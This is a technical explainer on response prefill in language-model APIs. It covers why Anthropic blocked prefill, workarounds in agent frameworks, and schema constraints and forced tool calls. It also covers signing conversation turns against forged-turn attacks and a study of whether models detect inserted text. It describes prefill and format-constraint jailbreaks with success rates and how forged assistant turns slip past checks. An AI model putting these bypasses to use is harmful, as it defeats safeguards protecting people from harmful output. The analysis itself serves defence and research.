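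Blocking prefills at the API has a much clearer effect. Prefill attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 90% of requests when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the model, but on 0% in Trend Micro's test, because Amazon's cloud service rejected every request that ended with an assistant message. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0%, because Anthropic had withdrawn prefill for that model. Both zeros result from the API's rule, so they don't show how either model would have continued the text.

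## Which providers still allow prefill, and what replaces it

Anthropic once recommended prefill but now rejects it on almost all its models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a "powerful technique" that could sometimes greatly improve Claude's performance. The API for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, returns an error if a request ends with an unfinished assistant message. Some other providers offer prefill as a named option in their APIs.

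### Anthropic's stated reason

The rule covers Claude Mythos Preview and every model from the 4.6 generation onward. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that both models still return the error, and tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Older models still accept prefills, but of these, Anthropic's prompting guide still lists only Claude Haiku 4.5 as current. Developers can still write assistant messages anywhere else in the transcript.

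Anthropic says its models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that developers no longer need prefill for most of what they used it for. The company gave the same reason in March 2026. That explains why developers can manage without prefill, but not why Anthropic removed it, since the company could have kept a feature that was no longer necessary.

Safety probably played a part, although Anthropic doesn't say so. In a footnote to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic explains that its internal investigator model can still use prefills, which help a little in getting the tested model to describe itself. Anthropic tells the scoring model not to count bad behavior after a prefill toward many of the scores, because prefills no longer present an opportunity for real-world misuse. Anthropic therefore knew that the change prevented one kind of misuse, whether or not that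 was the purpose.

Anthropic lists steering around unnecessary refusals as a common use of prefill. It now recommends making a clear request instead, because Claude has become better at judging when to refuse. A prefill that gets past an unnecessary refusal can also get past a necessary one, and the API has no simple way to allow prefills only against unnecessary refusals.

Another possible explanation is that the model can't think before starting its answer if the developer has already started it. But this can't fully explain the original decision, because Opus 4.6 didn't think unless the developer turned thinking on. It is a better reason for keeping the rule on Fable 5.2, where thinking is always on.

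### Agents that prefilled by accident

The change also broke software whose developers may never have intended to use prefill. An agent, a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools, builds its transcript automatically. If the agent sends a request when the latest entry is an assistant message, the API treats that message as a prefill.

A user of the forum software Discourse reported in *Discourse AI* that its bot stopped working after a switch from Claude 4.5 to 4.6, with an error that the conversation must end with a user message. *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models* (jcbjoe) describes the same error in Pipecat, a framework for voice agents. In June 2026 a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that more than 70% of requests were failing. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common such failures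 were.

The usual fix is to add a user message at the end of the conversation. jcbjoe suggested a blank one, which LiveKit, another voice framework, had already adopted. As of April 2026, Agno, a framework for building agents, adds the message automatically. According to Agno's *Anthropic Append Trailing User Message*, it reads "continue" unless the developer chooses other words. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the problem had caused "silent failures or malformed requests" and that the fix works the same way on Anthropic's own API and on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

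This repair turns the prefill into an inserted turn, so the model can change direction or refuse. It also puts words under the user label that no user wrote. A bare "continue" is usually harmless, but if the bicycle shop's bot has just asked a customer whether to cancel an order and the software adds "continue" on the customer's behalf, the bot could take it as a yes. A blank message is less likely to be misread this way.

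### Asking for an opening instead of writing it

Another workaround preserves more of prefill's original purpose. One developer published a wrapper for Anthropic's software library that converts a final assistant message into a system-prompt instruction to begin the reply with exactly that text. Existing code can keep sending prefills, and the model usually begins its reply as instructed.

The resemblance is closest when the request is harmless. Suppose the shop's ticket classifier needs every reply to start with an opening bracket, and the model obeys the instruction 99.9% of the time. About ten in 10,000 replies would start wrongly. A prefill would prevent these errors, but they matter little to the shop because its program could detect them and try again.

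For a harmful request, the gap is much wider. In the earlier invented bike lock example, the model had a 1.2% chance of getting through the first three tokens without starting a refusal, and a 91% chance of completing the answer after that. Suppose an instruction to use a compliant opening raised the 1.2% to 20%. The chance of a complete harmful answer would then be 0.20 × 0.91, or about 18%, compared with 91% when the developer writes the three tokens. The 20% is also invented, and the figure for a well-trained model should be far lower, because the model can recognize the instruction's purpose.

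Unlike a prefill, the instruction also has a place in the instruction hierarchy, so a model can weigh a developer's request to start in a certain way against the provider's rules. A model that always thinks can also reason before writing its first visible word.

When an instruction replaces prefill, the model writes the opening itself, so code that still joins the prefill to the reply will print the opening twice unless the wrapper removes one copy.

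### Current practice at other providers

Providers differ on whether the API accepts a final assistant message and whether the model continues it, and the two are easy to confuse. Kien Do's write-up for Trend Micro runs into this problem when it lists OpenAI among the providers that block prefill, yet reports attack results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Those models ran on Microsoft's cloud, so the results don't contradict a restriction on OpenAI's own service. They show that an OpenAI model can receive a request ending in an assistant message, but not that it treats the message as unfinished. OpenAI's API has no setting that marks an assistant message as unfinished, so "unsupported" describes OpenAI's position better than "blocked".

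According to their 2025 documentation, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) let developers set a flag on the last assistant message to tell the model to continue it. Because developers have to declare a prefill, the flag should prevent the accidental prefills that caused problems for agent software on Claude.

| Provider | What happens to an unfinished final assistant message | Basis |
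|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | The API rejects the request | Current documentation |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | The model continues it | Current documentation |
| OpenAI | No setting for continuing it; models on Microsoft's cloud accepted it but sometimes backtracked | Trend Micro's test |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted it | Trend Micro's test |
| xAI | Developers can put roles in any order, which doesn't establish that Grok continues the message | 2025 documentation |
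| DeepSeek | The model continues it if flagged, as a beta feature | 2025 documentation |
| Mistral | The model continues it if flagged | 2025 documentation |
| Moonshot | The model continues it if flagged | 2025 documentation |
| Alibaba | Qwen models continue it if flagged | 2025 documentation |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model; rejected for Llama 3.1 8B and for Claude 4.6 and later | Trend Micro's test, Agno |
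| Hosts of open-weight models | Depends on the host's software and chat template | How templates work |

The 2025 entries may be out of date, since any of these companies could have changed its policy as suddenly as Anthropic did. There is also little evidence about Google's newer models. In *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user found that creating a file failed with Claude but worked after switching to Gemini. The user suspected that the request ended with an assistant message. If so, Gemini accepted a final assistant message that Claude rejected, unless the tool formats its requests differently for each model.

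People can get around Amazon's refusal to accept prefill for Llama by downloading the model and running it themselves. Nobody outside Anthropic can download Claude, so when every official service refuses prefill, users have no ordinary way to prefill its responses.

### What replaces each use

Anthropic offers a substitute for each of the common uses it lists. Most are adequate, and some are better than the original.

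| Use of prefill | Substitute | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Producing JSON or a fixed label | Structured output, or a plain request with retries | Little |
| Skipping a preamble | An instruction to answer directly; code can strip any preamble that remains | A guarantee, though code can restore it |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request | The ability to override the model's judgment |
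| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest | An exact join |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn, a tool, or a summary of older turns | Little |
| Keeping a character's voice | A role in the system prompt | A guaranteed first line |

Structured output is the strongest replacement, because it controls the whole reply and not just its start. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted format. In the usual implementation, software removes every token that would break the schema at each step, and the model chooses among those that remain. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token t is

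P′(t) = P(t) / (sum of P(s) for every token s in A)

Suppose each label is one token, and the ticket classifier gives "delivery" a probability of 50%, "repair" 7% and "refund" 3%, with the remaining 40% going to openings such as "This ticket is about". A schema that permits only the three labels rules out those openings and scales up the label probabilities in proportion, to 83%, 12% and 5%.

Anthropic suggests first simply asking the model for the format, since newer models can reliably match complex schemas when asked. Organizations that manage their own encryption keys have no other choice on Fable 5.2, because they can't use structured output there, although they can on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic tells them to check the output's format in their own code.

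Without prefill, a developer can continue an interrupted reply by sending a user message that quotes the last few lines and asks for the rest, but this works less well. If one of the shop's repair guides stops in the middle of a word, a prefill lets the model finish the word. A user message starts a new reply, which might repeat a sentence or change the numbering. Anthropic recommends retrying the request if this doesn't inconvenience the user. This is sensible for short answers, but regenerating a long one is expensive.

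The same problem affects any task that requires continuing someone else's text exactly. A novelist may want the model to continue from mid-sentence, and a code editor may need to complete a half-written line. A developer can ask for only the missing words, but nothing forces the model to treat the existing text as the beginning of its own output. A schema doesn't help much, because it controls the structure of the text and not how smoothly it continues what came before. External safety researchers have also lost a testing tool.

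### The risk in controlling the format

Any control strong enough to guarantee a format can also remove a model's usual way of refusing. The formula for structured output is the same whether the excluded 40% is refusals or small talk. Where a schema permits only one token, that token gets a probability of 100%, as if the developer had prefilled it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, exploited this by keeping the prompt innocuous and putting the harmful part of the request into the format rules, where a filter that read only the messages would have missed it. They obtained harmful answers from both open-weight and commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

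Replacing prefill with structured output therefore leaves some of the risk in place, and how much depends on the schema. The model can write a refusal in a free-text field, but a list of fixed values may leave it no way to refuse. The ticket classifier uses such a list, though forcing a choice between "delivery", "refund" and "repair" can't do much damage.

Providers can also limit this risk in ways that weren't available for prefill. They can run a filter on the developer's schema, restrict how much fixed text it contains, and let the model refuse without following the schema. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field, so they don't have to fit the developer's format. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude, the API lists refusal as the stop reason, and Anthropic tells developers to check for this before reading the content. Providers can still run an output filter on answers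 written as JSON to catch harmful ones.

### Why newer Claude models refuse forced tool calls

Developers can also constrain how a reply begins by forcing a tool call. APIs usually let the model decide whether to call a tool, but some also let the developer require a call. The bicycle shop might require an order lookup before the bot says anything about a delivery. Many developers have forced tool calls just to get JSON, since a call's arguments follow a schema.

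A developer can force the model to call a chosen tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API does this by prefilling the assistant message so that the reply has to begin with a call. Anthropic continued to use prefill in this way after it stopped accepting prefills from developers.

Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's top models no longer let developers force a tool call. Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer tries, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* announces the same restriction for that model. Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and the corresponding Mythos models also reject forced calls. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accept them, but skip thinking when a call is forced.

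This time Anthropic gave a technical reason. *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model always thinks before answering and that a forced tool call would skip this step. The model would then reason inside the tool's arguments, which makes them worse. For example, if the shop's lookup tool expected an order number, the model might fill the field with a discussion of which of the customer's two orders was relevant.

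The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Fable 5, which also had thinking permanently on, accepted forced calls, so always-on thinking didn't require the restriction. Anthropic also still tells developers that, according to its tests, forcing a call "should not reduce performance". That advice may date from models that did less thinking, or may concern only the loss of the explanation that normally comes before a call.

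Anthropic may also refuse forced tool calls to keep Claude's reasoning hidden, though it doesn't give this as a reason. It encrypts that reasoning partly to stop other companies from training models on it, but developers can read tool arguments. If a forced call makes Claude work through a problem in those arguments, developers can see some of what the encryption hides. Anthropic already warns that a more obvious method, a tool parameter asking for Claude's step-by-step reasoning, may trigger a refusal for "reasoning extraction".

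The restriction also broke some requests sent through LiteLLM, software that translates requests between providers' formats. LiteLLM converts OpenAI's setting for a required tool call into Anthropic's equivalent, so these requests worked on Fable 5 but fail on Fable 5.1, even if developers never used Anthropic's setting themselves.

The recommended replacement again separates the choice of action from the format. The developer leaves the choice to the model, names the tool in the instructions and turns on a strict mode that makes any call match the schema. If the application requires the call and the user didn't ask for it, Anthropic suggests following the user's latest message with a system message that says this turn must begin with the call. The shop could do this whenever a customer asks about a delivery.

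Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions reliably but doesn't publish a failure rate. A shop that can't tolerate a missed lookup should have its program check that the model made the call and ask again if it didn't. The program could also run the lookup itself and give the model the result.

Developers who used prefill only to get JSON can use structured output instead. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, points out that structured output constrains the format without skipping the model's reasoning. Reasoning before answering matters for safety as well as quality. Prefill attacks on gpt-oss-120b, for example, worked far better when they made the model skip its reasoning. A model that reasons first can recognize a harmful request before the schema limits what it can write, although it still needs some way to refuse.

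## Signed reasoning and the proposal to sign every model turn

A provider can verify that its model wrote a turn by attaching a code when the model produces it and checking the code when the developer sends the turn back. Anthropic and Google already do this for some of their models' output, mainly the reasoning. In March 2025, Microsoft proposed doing it for whole conversations, so that a provider could detect a forged assistant turn before the model reads it.

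### How a keyed code reveals an edit

The provider keeps a secret key and feeds it, together with the text, into a function that outputs a short code. Nobody can work out the right code for a text without the key, and changing the text changes the code. Cryptographers call this a message authentication code, while API documentation usually calls it a signature. To protect a conversation, the provider computes the code over the new turn and everything before it:

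t = MAC(K, m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

K is the key, m₁ to mₙ are the messages so far, ending with the model's new turn, and t is the code the API returns with that turn. On the next request, the provider recomputes the code from the messages it receives. If the result doesn't match the code sent with them, something has changed. The provider needs to store only the key, not the conversation, so the API can stay stateless.

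A toy version shows which edits this catches. Suppose a number represents each message in the bicycle shop's chat: 412 for the customer's question about order 4417, 105 for the bot's answer that the parcel left on Tuesday, 238 for the question about changing the address, and 561 for the bot's reply. The key is 37. For each new message, the provider multiplies the running result by 37, adds the message's number and keeps the last three digits. After the bot's first answer, the sum is 412 × 37 + 105 = 15,349, so the first code is 349. The customer's second question brings the running result to 151, and the bot's second answer brings it to 148, which is the second code.

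The table shows what the provider would compute on the next request.

| What the developer changed | First code (should be 349) | Second code (should be 148) | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 349 | 148 | No |
| Edited the bot's first answer (105 becomes 106) | 350 | 517 | Yes |
| Edited the customer's first question (412 becomes 413) | 386 | 801 | Yes |
| Deleted the first question and answer | None left | 367 | Yes |
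| Deleted the second question and answer | 349 | None left | No |

Editing one of the bot's answers invalidates the signature on that answer and on every later one, even if the later answers are unchanged.

A developer can delete the end of the conversation without being detected, because each code covers only what came before it. They can also return to an earlier point, ask the same question many times and keep the reply they like best. The code on that reply proves that the model wrote it, but not that the model usually answers that way.

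Anyone who saw a few of these toy messages and codes could work out that the key is 37. Real functions, such as HMAC-SHA256, are designed to prevent this. Their codes can be 256 bits long, so a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right.

The provider also needs a rule for assistant turns that arrive without a code. If it accepts them, a forger can leave the code out.

### Codes that outsiders could check

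Checking a keyed code requires the same key as creating one, so the code is proof only to the provider. Suppose a customer has a screenshot of a shop's bot promising a full refund, and the shop denies that the bot wrote it. The customer can't check a keyed code without the provider's help. Even then, a court would have to take the provider's word, since the provider could have created the code itself.

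With a public signature, the provider signs with a private key and publishes a matching key that lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The customer could then show a court or a journalist that the model wrote the promise. If a developer moved a conversation to a second provider, that provider could also check the turns from the first.

Such a signature would have to cover the context to mean much. Otherwise somebody could ask the model to write lines for a dishonest mechanic in a play and present one as the shop's advice. But if the signature covers everything before the turn, anyone who checks it normally has to see all of that too, including the shop's confidential system prompt. A provider could instead sign a fingerprint of the earlier messages, a short value computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. Outsiders could then confirm the turn without reading those messages,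 but they wouldn't know whether it came from a play.

Public signatures would also make leaks more damaging, because the people in a leaked conversation could no longer plausibly call it a fake. A signature on the model's reply wouldn't prove what the customer saw, since the shop's application may have edited the reply before displaying it.

Anthropic's current signatures serve Anthropic and not outsiders. Anthropic's *Thinking* tells developers to treat the signature as opaque and not to interpret it.

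### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Each of Claude's reasoning blocks has a signature field, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When a developer sends the block back, the API decrypts this copy and verifies that Claude generated it. Any readable text in the block is a summary written by a different model. Developers can choose not to receive the summary, and Anthropic ignores any text they put in its place.

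The signature proves that Claude wrote the reasoning, but not that it did so in this conversation. Preserved thinking adds a check for that. Anthropic introduced it to make it harder for others to extract Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillation campaigns by around 90% to 99%. That figure covers all the methods together, so it doesn't show how much preserved thinking contributes.

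Preserved thinking ties each block to the conversation before it, to certain models and, in some cases, to an account.

The API runs a prefix check to make sure that nothing in the conversation before the block has changed, including the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists common causes of failure, such as an edited, reordered or removed turn, a temporary reminder that the developer later took out, and a rebuilt system prompt or tool list. A request can also fail the check without the developer editing anything. If the shop's bot gets its tools from an outside server and that server's list changes between requests, Anthropic treats the change as an edit for reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2, but not for reasoning from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

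By default, a request that fails the check returns an error, which may identify the part that changed. Retrying the same request fails again because the history still contains the edit. Developers can instead have the API drop the first mismatched block and every reasoning block after it, or they can remove those blocks themselves. The request then succeeds, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because Claude may use more tokens without its earlier reasoning.

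If someone alters the signature itself, Anthropic returns an error that the option to drop blocks doesn't fix. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* describes a separate error that developers get if they edit, reorder or leave out reasoning in the most recent assistant message.

The restriction on which models can read reasoning mostly works in one direction. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from the smaller Haiku 5.5, but not the reverse. If the shop sends hard questions to Fable 5.2 and easy ones to Haiku 5.5, Haiku receives Fable's visible answers but not the reasoning behind them. The API leaves out the unreadable blocks without returning an error or charging for them. It doesn't alter the developer's copy of the history, so Fable 5.2 can read those blocks again when the conversation returns to it.

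On four recent models, reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, such as another account in the same organization. The API drops reasoning from any other account and processes the request without it. Anthropic gives two reasons for this restriction. Encrypted reasoning can contain private information that people sharing a transcript would not notice, and people who harvest transcripts could otherwise move them to new accounts after a ban.

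| Model | Prefix check on accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Prefix check on older accounts | Reasoning works only in its own account or a linked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. On Fable 5.1, it recorded mismatches from older accounts but didn't act on them unless the developer asked it to. In September, Anthropic said it planned to enforce the check for every account on future models, and it now does so on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify because Anthropic's September guide exempted it from the check, but Anthropic now lists it among the models with preserved thinking.

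Developers who reach Claude through an intermediary may not know which rule applies. OpenRouter warns that enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which company serves the request. Some companies already return the error and others could start to, so OpenRouter advises developers not to rely on edits succeeding.

### What Google and OpenAI protect

Google calls its encrypted records of Gemini's reasoning "thought signatures". Gemini 3 attaches them to tool calls, or to the last part of a reply that contains no call. The API requires a signature on the first tool call in each step since the user's most recent ordinary message. If the shop's bot looks up an order and a courier at the same time, only the first call has a signature. If it looks up the courier after reading the result of the order lookup, both calls need one.

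The API doesn't check signatures on text or on tool calls from earlier turns. For calls that Gemini didn't make, a developer can put one of two documented placeholder phrases in the signature field, and the API skips the check. This covers calls the developer's own program ran and imported conversations.

Since any developer can use the placeholder, the check can't establish who made a tool call. It is better at keeping developers from losing reasoning by accident. Google says Gemini relies on the signature to process a tool's result correctly, so if there were no check, a developer who forgot to send the signature back would get worse answers without knowing why.

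OpenAI gives developers two ways to carry reasoning over to the next request. They can let OpenAI store the conversation, and the reasoning stays on its servers for the next request to refer to. Developers who don't want OpenAI to store their data can instead receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider protects | Reasoning and its link to everything before it | Reasoning attached to recent tool calls | Reasoning, either stored or encrypted |
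| What happens after a failed check or an edit | An error, or Claude continues without the reasoning | An error if a required signature is missing | The newest models drop the reasoning |
| Can a developer write the visible text of an assistant turn? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three companies therefore protect the reasoning but let developers write the visible text. Software that works with several providers depends on this. TanStack's *Thinking & Reasoning*, the documentation for one such library, explains that the library returns reasoning only to the model that produced it and sends history from any other model as plain text.

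### A history with no reasoning in it

Anthropic's API appears to accept an invented history made only of text without any prefix check. Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly, but several of its instructions imply it.

The check applies to requests that send reasoning blocks back. Anthropic allows developers to omit earlier reasoning except while Claude is in the middle of using a tool, but they can't remove a block from between two that they keep. Claude can also skip reasoning on simple questions, so an assistant turn without any is normal. After a failed check, Anthropic tells developers to remove the affected reasoning and leave the rest of each turn in place. The edited text then goes through. A sample request from Anthropic for Fable 5.1 includes an earlier assistant turn, about an order for headphones, with one line of text and no reasoning or signature.

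OpenRouter similarly concludes that compaction never causes a mismatch when it replaces the whole conversation with one summary and a new user message. It can cause one when it keeps some recent turns after the summary, because their reasoning depends on the text that the summary replaced.

The check also allows additions at the end, such as another provider's turn, so an invented turn placed there passes too.

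Preserved thinking therefore does little against the forged turn in which the shop's bot offers to explain how to get through a bike lock, because someone who invents the whole conversation has no genuine reasoning to lose. The check is designed to keep encrypted reasoning from being extracted, so it doesn't need to cover an invented history, which contains none.

### What signing every turn would stop

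Microsoft proposed that providers either sign conversation histories or keep a limited record of each conversation on their own servers, and thought commercial providers could adopt either measure immediately. It gave little detail about either and didn't explain what should happen to a greeting, a sample answer or a redacted reply.

If a provider signed every assistant turn and rejected any that lacked a valid code, the forged offer about the bike lock would never reach the model. The Context Compliance Attack, which Microsoft was responding to, would fail in its usual form because it needs a forged assistant turn. The rule would also protect customers of careless developers. If a visitor rewrote the bot's last answer in the browser, the provider would reject the request even if the shop forwarded it.

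The code would also have to cover the model's name. Otherwise a developer could get a genuine turn from an older, more compliant model and continue the conversation on a newer one. Anthropic already records which model produced each reasoning block, so this part seems easy.

Someone could still imitate a conversation inside a user message or replace the system prompt. They could also talk the model into a small concession and build on it. The signature on the compromising turn would then be valid, because the model really wrote it.

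Keeping the history on the server prevents forgery only if the provider also refuses assistant turns written by developers. OpenAI's stored conversations accept such turns, so they don't prevent forgery.

A server-held record catches one edit that the keyed code misses. In the toy example, the developer deleted the last question and answer, and the remaining code still matched. A server that stored the latest state of the conversation would detect the deletion. That may not always be welcome, since many chat applications let people go back, reword a question and get a new answer.

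### What it would cost

Signing takes far less computation than running a language model. Nearly all of the burden falls on developers who have good reasons to change the record.

Compaction is the easiest of these to accommodate. A provider that rejects unsigned assistant turns can write and sign the summary itself. Anthropic's compaction shows that this can work: Anthropic says the prefix check never fails when the server summarizes automatically at a set length. The developer gives up some control, though. The shop might want a summary that keeps every order number and leaves out the small talk, and it would depend on the provider to offer that.

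Removing secrets is much harder. Suppose a customer pastes a card number into the chat just before the bot's third reply, and the shop discovers it after the twentieth. Under Anthropic's current rule, deleting the number means losing any reasoning from the last 18 replies but keeping their text. If the provider signed every visible turn, the deletion would invalidate those replies too, so the shop would have to leave the card number in the record or abandon almost the entire conversation.

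A more flexible kind of signature, called a redactable signature, could reduce this problem. The provider would compute a separate fingerprint for each sentence, mixing in a random value so that nobody could guess a short secret from its fingerprint, and then sign the list of fingerprints. To remove the card number, the shop would delete the sentence containing it and that sentence's random value but keep the fingerprint. The signature would still be valid, and the provider could see that something was missing.

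They allow deletions but not additions, as redaction requires. But deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. If the bot offered a customer a refund in one sentence and said in the next that it applied only if the workshop found a fault, deleting the second sentence would leave an unconditional promise.

Switching providers would also become difficult. A company can't check a competitor's keyed codes, so it would have to reject the imported turns or accept them unsigned, which would again let developers write model turns themselves. Signatures can work across several hosts when one company controls the signatures. Anthropic accepts most of its signatures on its own API and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with exceptions for the models that tie reasoning to an account. Competing companies would need public signatures and an agreement about whose signatures to trust. No model provider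 could sign a message from the shop's own staff, so human takeovers would need a different label.

Signing is better for privacy than storage because the provider doesn't have to keep any text. If the server holds the history, the provider has to keep every conversation for as long as customers might want to resume it. As a compromise, the server can keep only a fingerprint of the latest version while the developer continues to send the text. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints of a million conversations would take up 32 megabytes.

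The difference matters less for models whose providers already require data retention. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5.2 to accept 30 days of retention unless it has specifically agreed otherwise, but it doesn't require this for Opus 5.5. A customer that chose Opus 5.5 to avoid retention would lose that advantage if Anthropic moved all histories to its servers.

Both of Microsoft's measures make developers more dependent on their provider. A signed history is fully usable only with the company that holds the key, and if that company retires an old key, it may no longer be able to validate old conversations. Anthropic's treatment of reasoning illustrates the risk. On several models, Anthropic may omit reasoning that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds because the text is intact. If text needed the same approval, a suspended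 account's customers could lose their conversations.

| | Reject unsigned turns | Hold the history on the server and accept only new user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Forged assistant turns | Stopped | Stopped |
| Returning to an earlier point | Still possible | The provider can prevent it |
| Compaction | The provider has to write or approve the summary | The provider has to write or approve the summary |
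| Removing a secret | Invalidates later turns, unless the signature allows deletions | Needs a deletion feature |
| Switching providers | Needs public signatures and mutual trust | Needs a way to export and import histories |
| Privacy | No extra storage | The provider stores the text, or at least a fingerprint |

Some developers would hardly notice a signing requirement, because they already have a financial reason to leave old turns alone. The API can reuse its earlier work when a request starts with the same text as a previous one. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reused text and $8 for ordinary input. An application that only adds to its history gets the lower price on that history and would pass a signature check without any changes.

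A provider could also sign every turn but still accept turns without a valid signature. It would then know which turns its model wrote, and it could tell the model that the rest came from the developer or run stricter filters on them. The shop's greetings, sample answers and redacted replies would still work. However, forged turns could also reach the model, so the protection would depend on how well the model and the filters used the information.

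### Why none of this binds an open-weight model

A signature check works because developers can reach the model only through the provider. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the software that assembles the transcript, so they can leave out the check. Storing the conversation history on a server doesn't help either, because they control the server. A company that hosts open-weight models for others could check signatures, but its customers could avoid the check by downloading the same models and running them themselves.

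In principle, a model with the redesigned input that Microsoft mentions would not treat text as its own unless the text had a valid code. The model would also need a way to sign its new turns. If the signing key were among the downloaded files, the person running the model could find it and sign forged turns. Keeping the key on someone else's server would prevent this, but the model could not run without that server.

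Anyone running an open-weight model can change its parameters and the software around them, so they could disable even a working signature check. They can also choose the model's next tokens directly, which has the same effect as a prefill. Signatures could at most make tampering less convenient.

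## Whether models notice inserted text, and what that means for safety testing

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't require a signature on the visible text of an assistant turn, so their signature checks don't stop a developer from making up that text. If a model could detect text it hadn't written, it could treat that text with suspicion without any change to the API. But that ability would also interfere with safety tests, because researchers often write assistant turns to see how a model behaves in situations it would rarely reach on its own.

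In June 2026, Wang and colleagues from the research center Constellation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed study of this ability, which they call prefill awareness.

### Detecting planted text and resisting it

A model that rejects a transcript in which it plans to take over the world may be objecting to the content without noticing that somebody else wrote it. To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues started with 1,527 everyday questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven different wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

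They then planted text that argued for the other answer. They put it at the start of the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final answer. To measure detection, they asked the model afterward whether any of its text had been inserted, and it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. To measure resistance, they checked whether the model's final answer differed from the planted one, regardless of whether it had noticed the insertion.

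| Where the text was planted | Opus 4.5 detected it | Followed it, then detected it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never mistook its own text for inserted text. Across the eight models in this experiment, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Four of the eight models detected almost none of the inserted text.

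To compare models, Wang and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a model's own text and to text from elsewhere:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own text accepted + share of planted text detected)

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on its own text and its accuracy on planted text. A model that accepts all of its own text and detects 35% of planted text scores 67.5%. A model that disowns everything scores 50%, the same as guessing. Ordinary accuracy can hide this failure, since the same model would be right 90% of the time if 90 of 100 passages were planted. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%, depending on where the text was.

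### What gives planted text away

Claude models detected planted text mostly by its style. When another model reworded the text but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewording had no consistent effect on whether models resisted the text. Resistance depended on what the text argued for, and all eight models were far more likely to depart from text that contradicted their usual preference than from text that supported it.

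This gap widened when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with more serious questions, about ethics and matters such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the planted reasoning, up from 49% on everyday questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the planted text fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it complained about the question or described the planted text as its own mistake, for example by saying it had overthought its earlier answer. It almost never said someone else had written the text.

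Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Their standard question explained that somebody might have inserted text, and Opus 4.5 did worse when they left out that explanation. It did much better when they let it reason before answering or gave it a list of signs to look for. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of planted reasoning, and its balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose from near chance to about 70%.

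The 95% figure probably overstates what the model could do in practice. Customers can't write Claude's real reasoning, so the researchers imitated it with visible tags in the reply. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged planted reasoning, it cited odd structure 97% of the time, mainly those tags. It may have been noticing the unusual format more than recognizing that the reasoning wasn't its own.

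Warning Opus 4.5 about inserted text in the system prompt raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But in the test with earlier turns, the warning also raised the rate at which the model abandoned its genuine answer from 1% to 12%.

Inserted text that imitates a model's usual style can be much harder for the model to detect. In the main experiment, each model wrote the text that the researchers later inserted into its own transcript. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 five of its ordinary answers to imitate, the detection rate fell from 34%, 35% and 9% in the three positions to 6%, 0% and 0%.

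Models may also have evidence of inserted text that doesn't depend on style. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and say why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". When they told the model to check its answer, it reported a prefill. When they replaced its stored internal activity for the user's question with activity from a question about haggis, the model stopped reporting a prefill. This worked on all five subjects they tried, although some suspicion remained on one. The model seems to compare its reply with a trace of what it was going to say.

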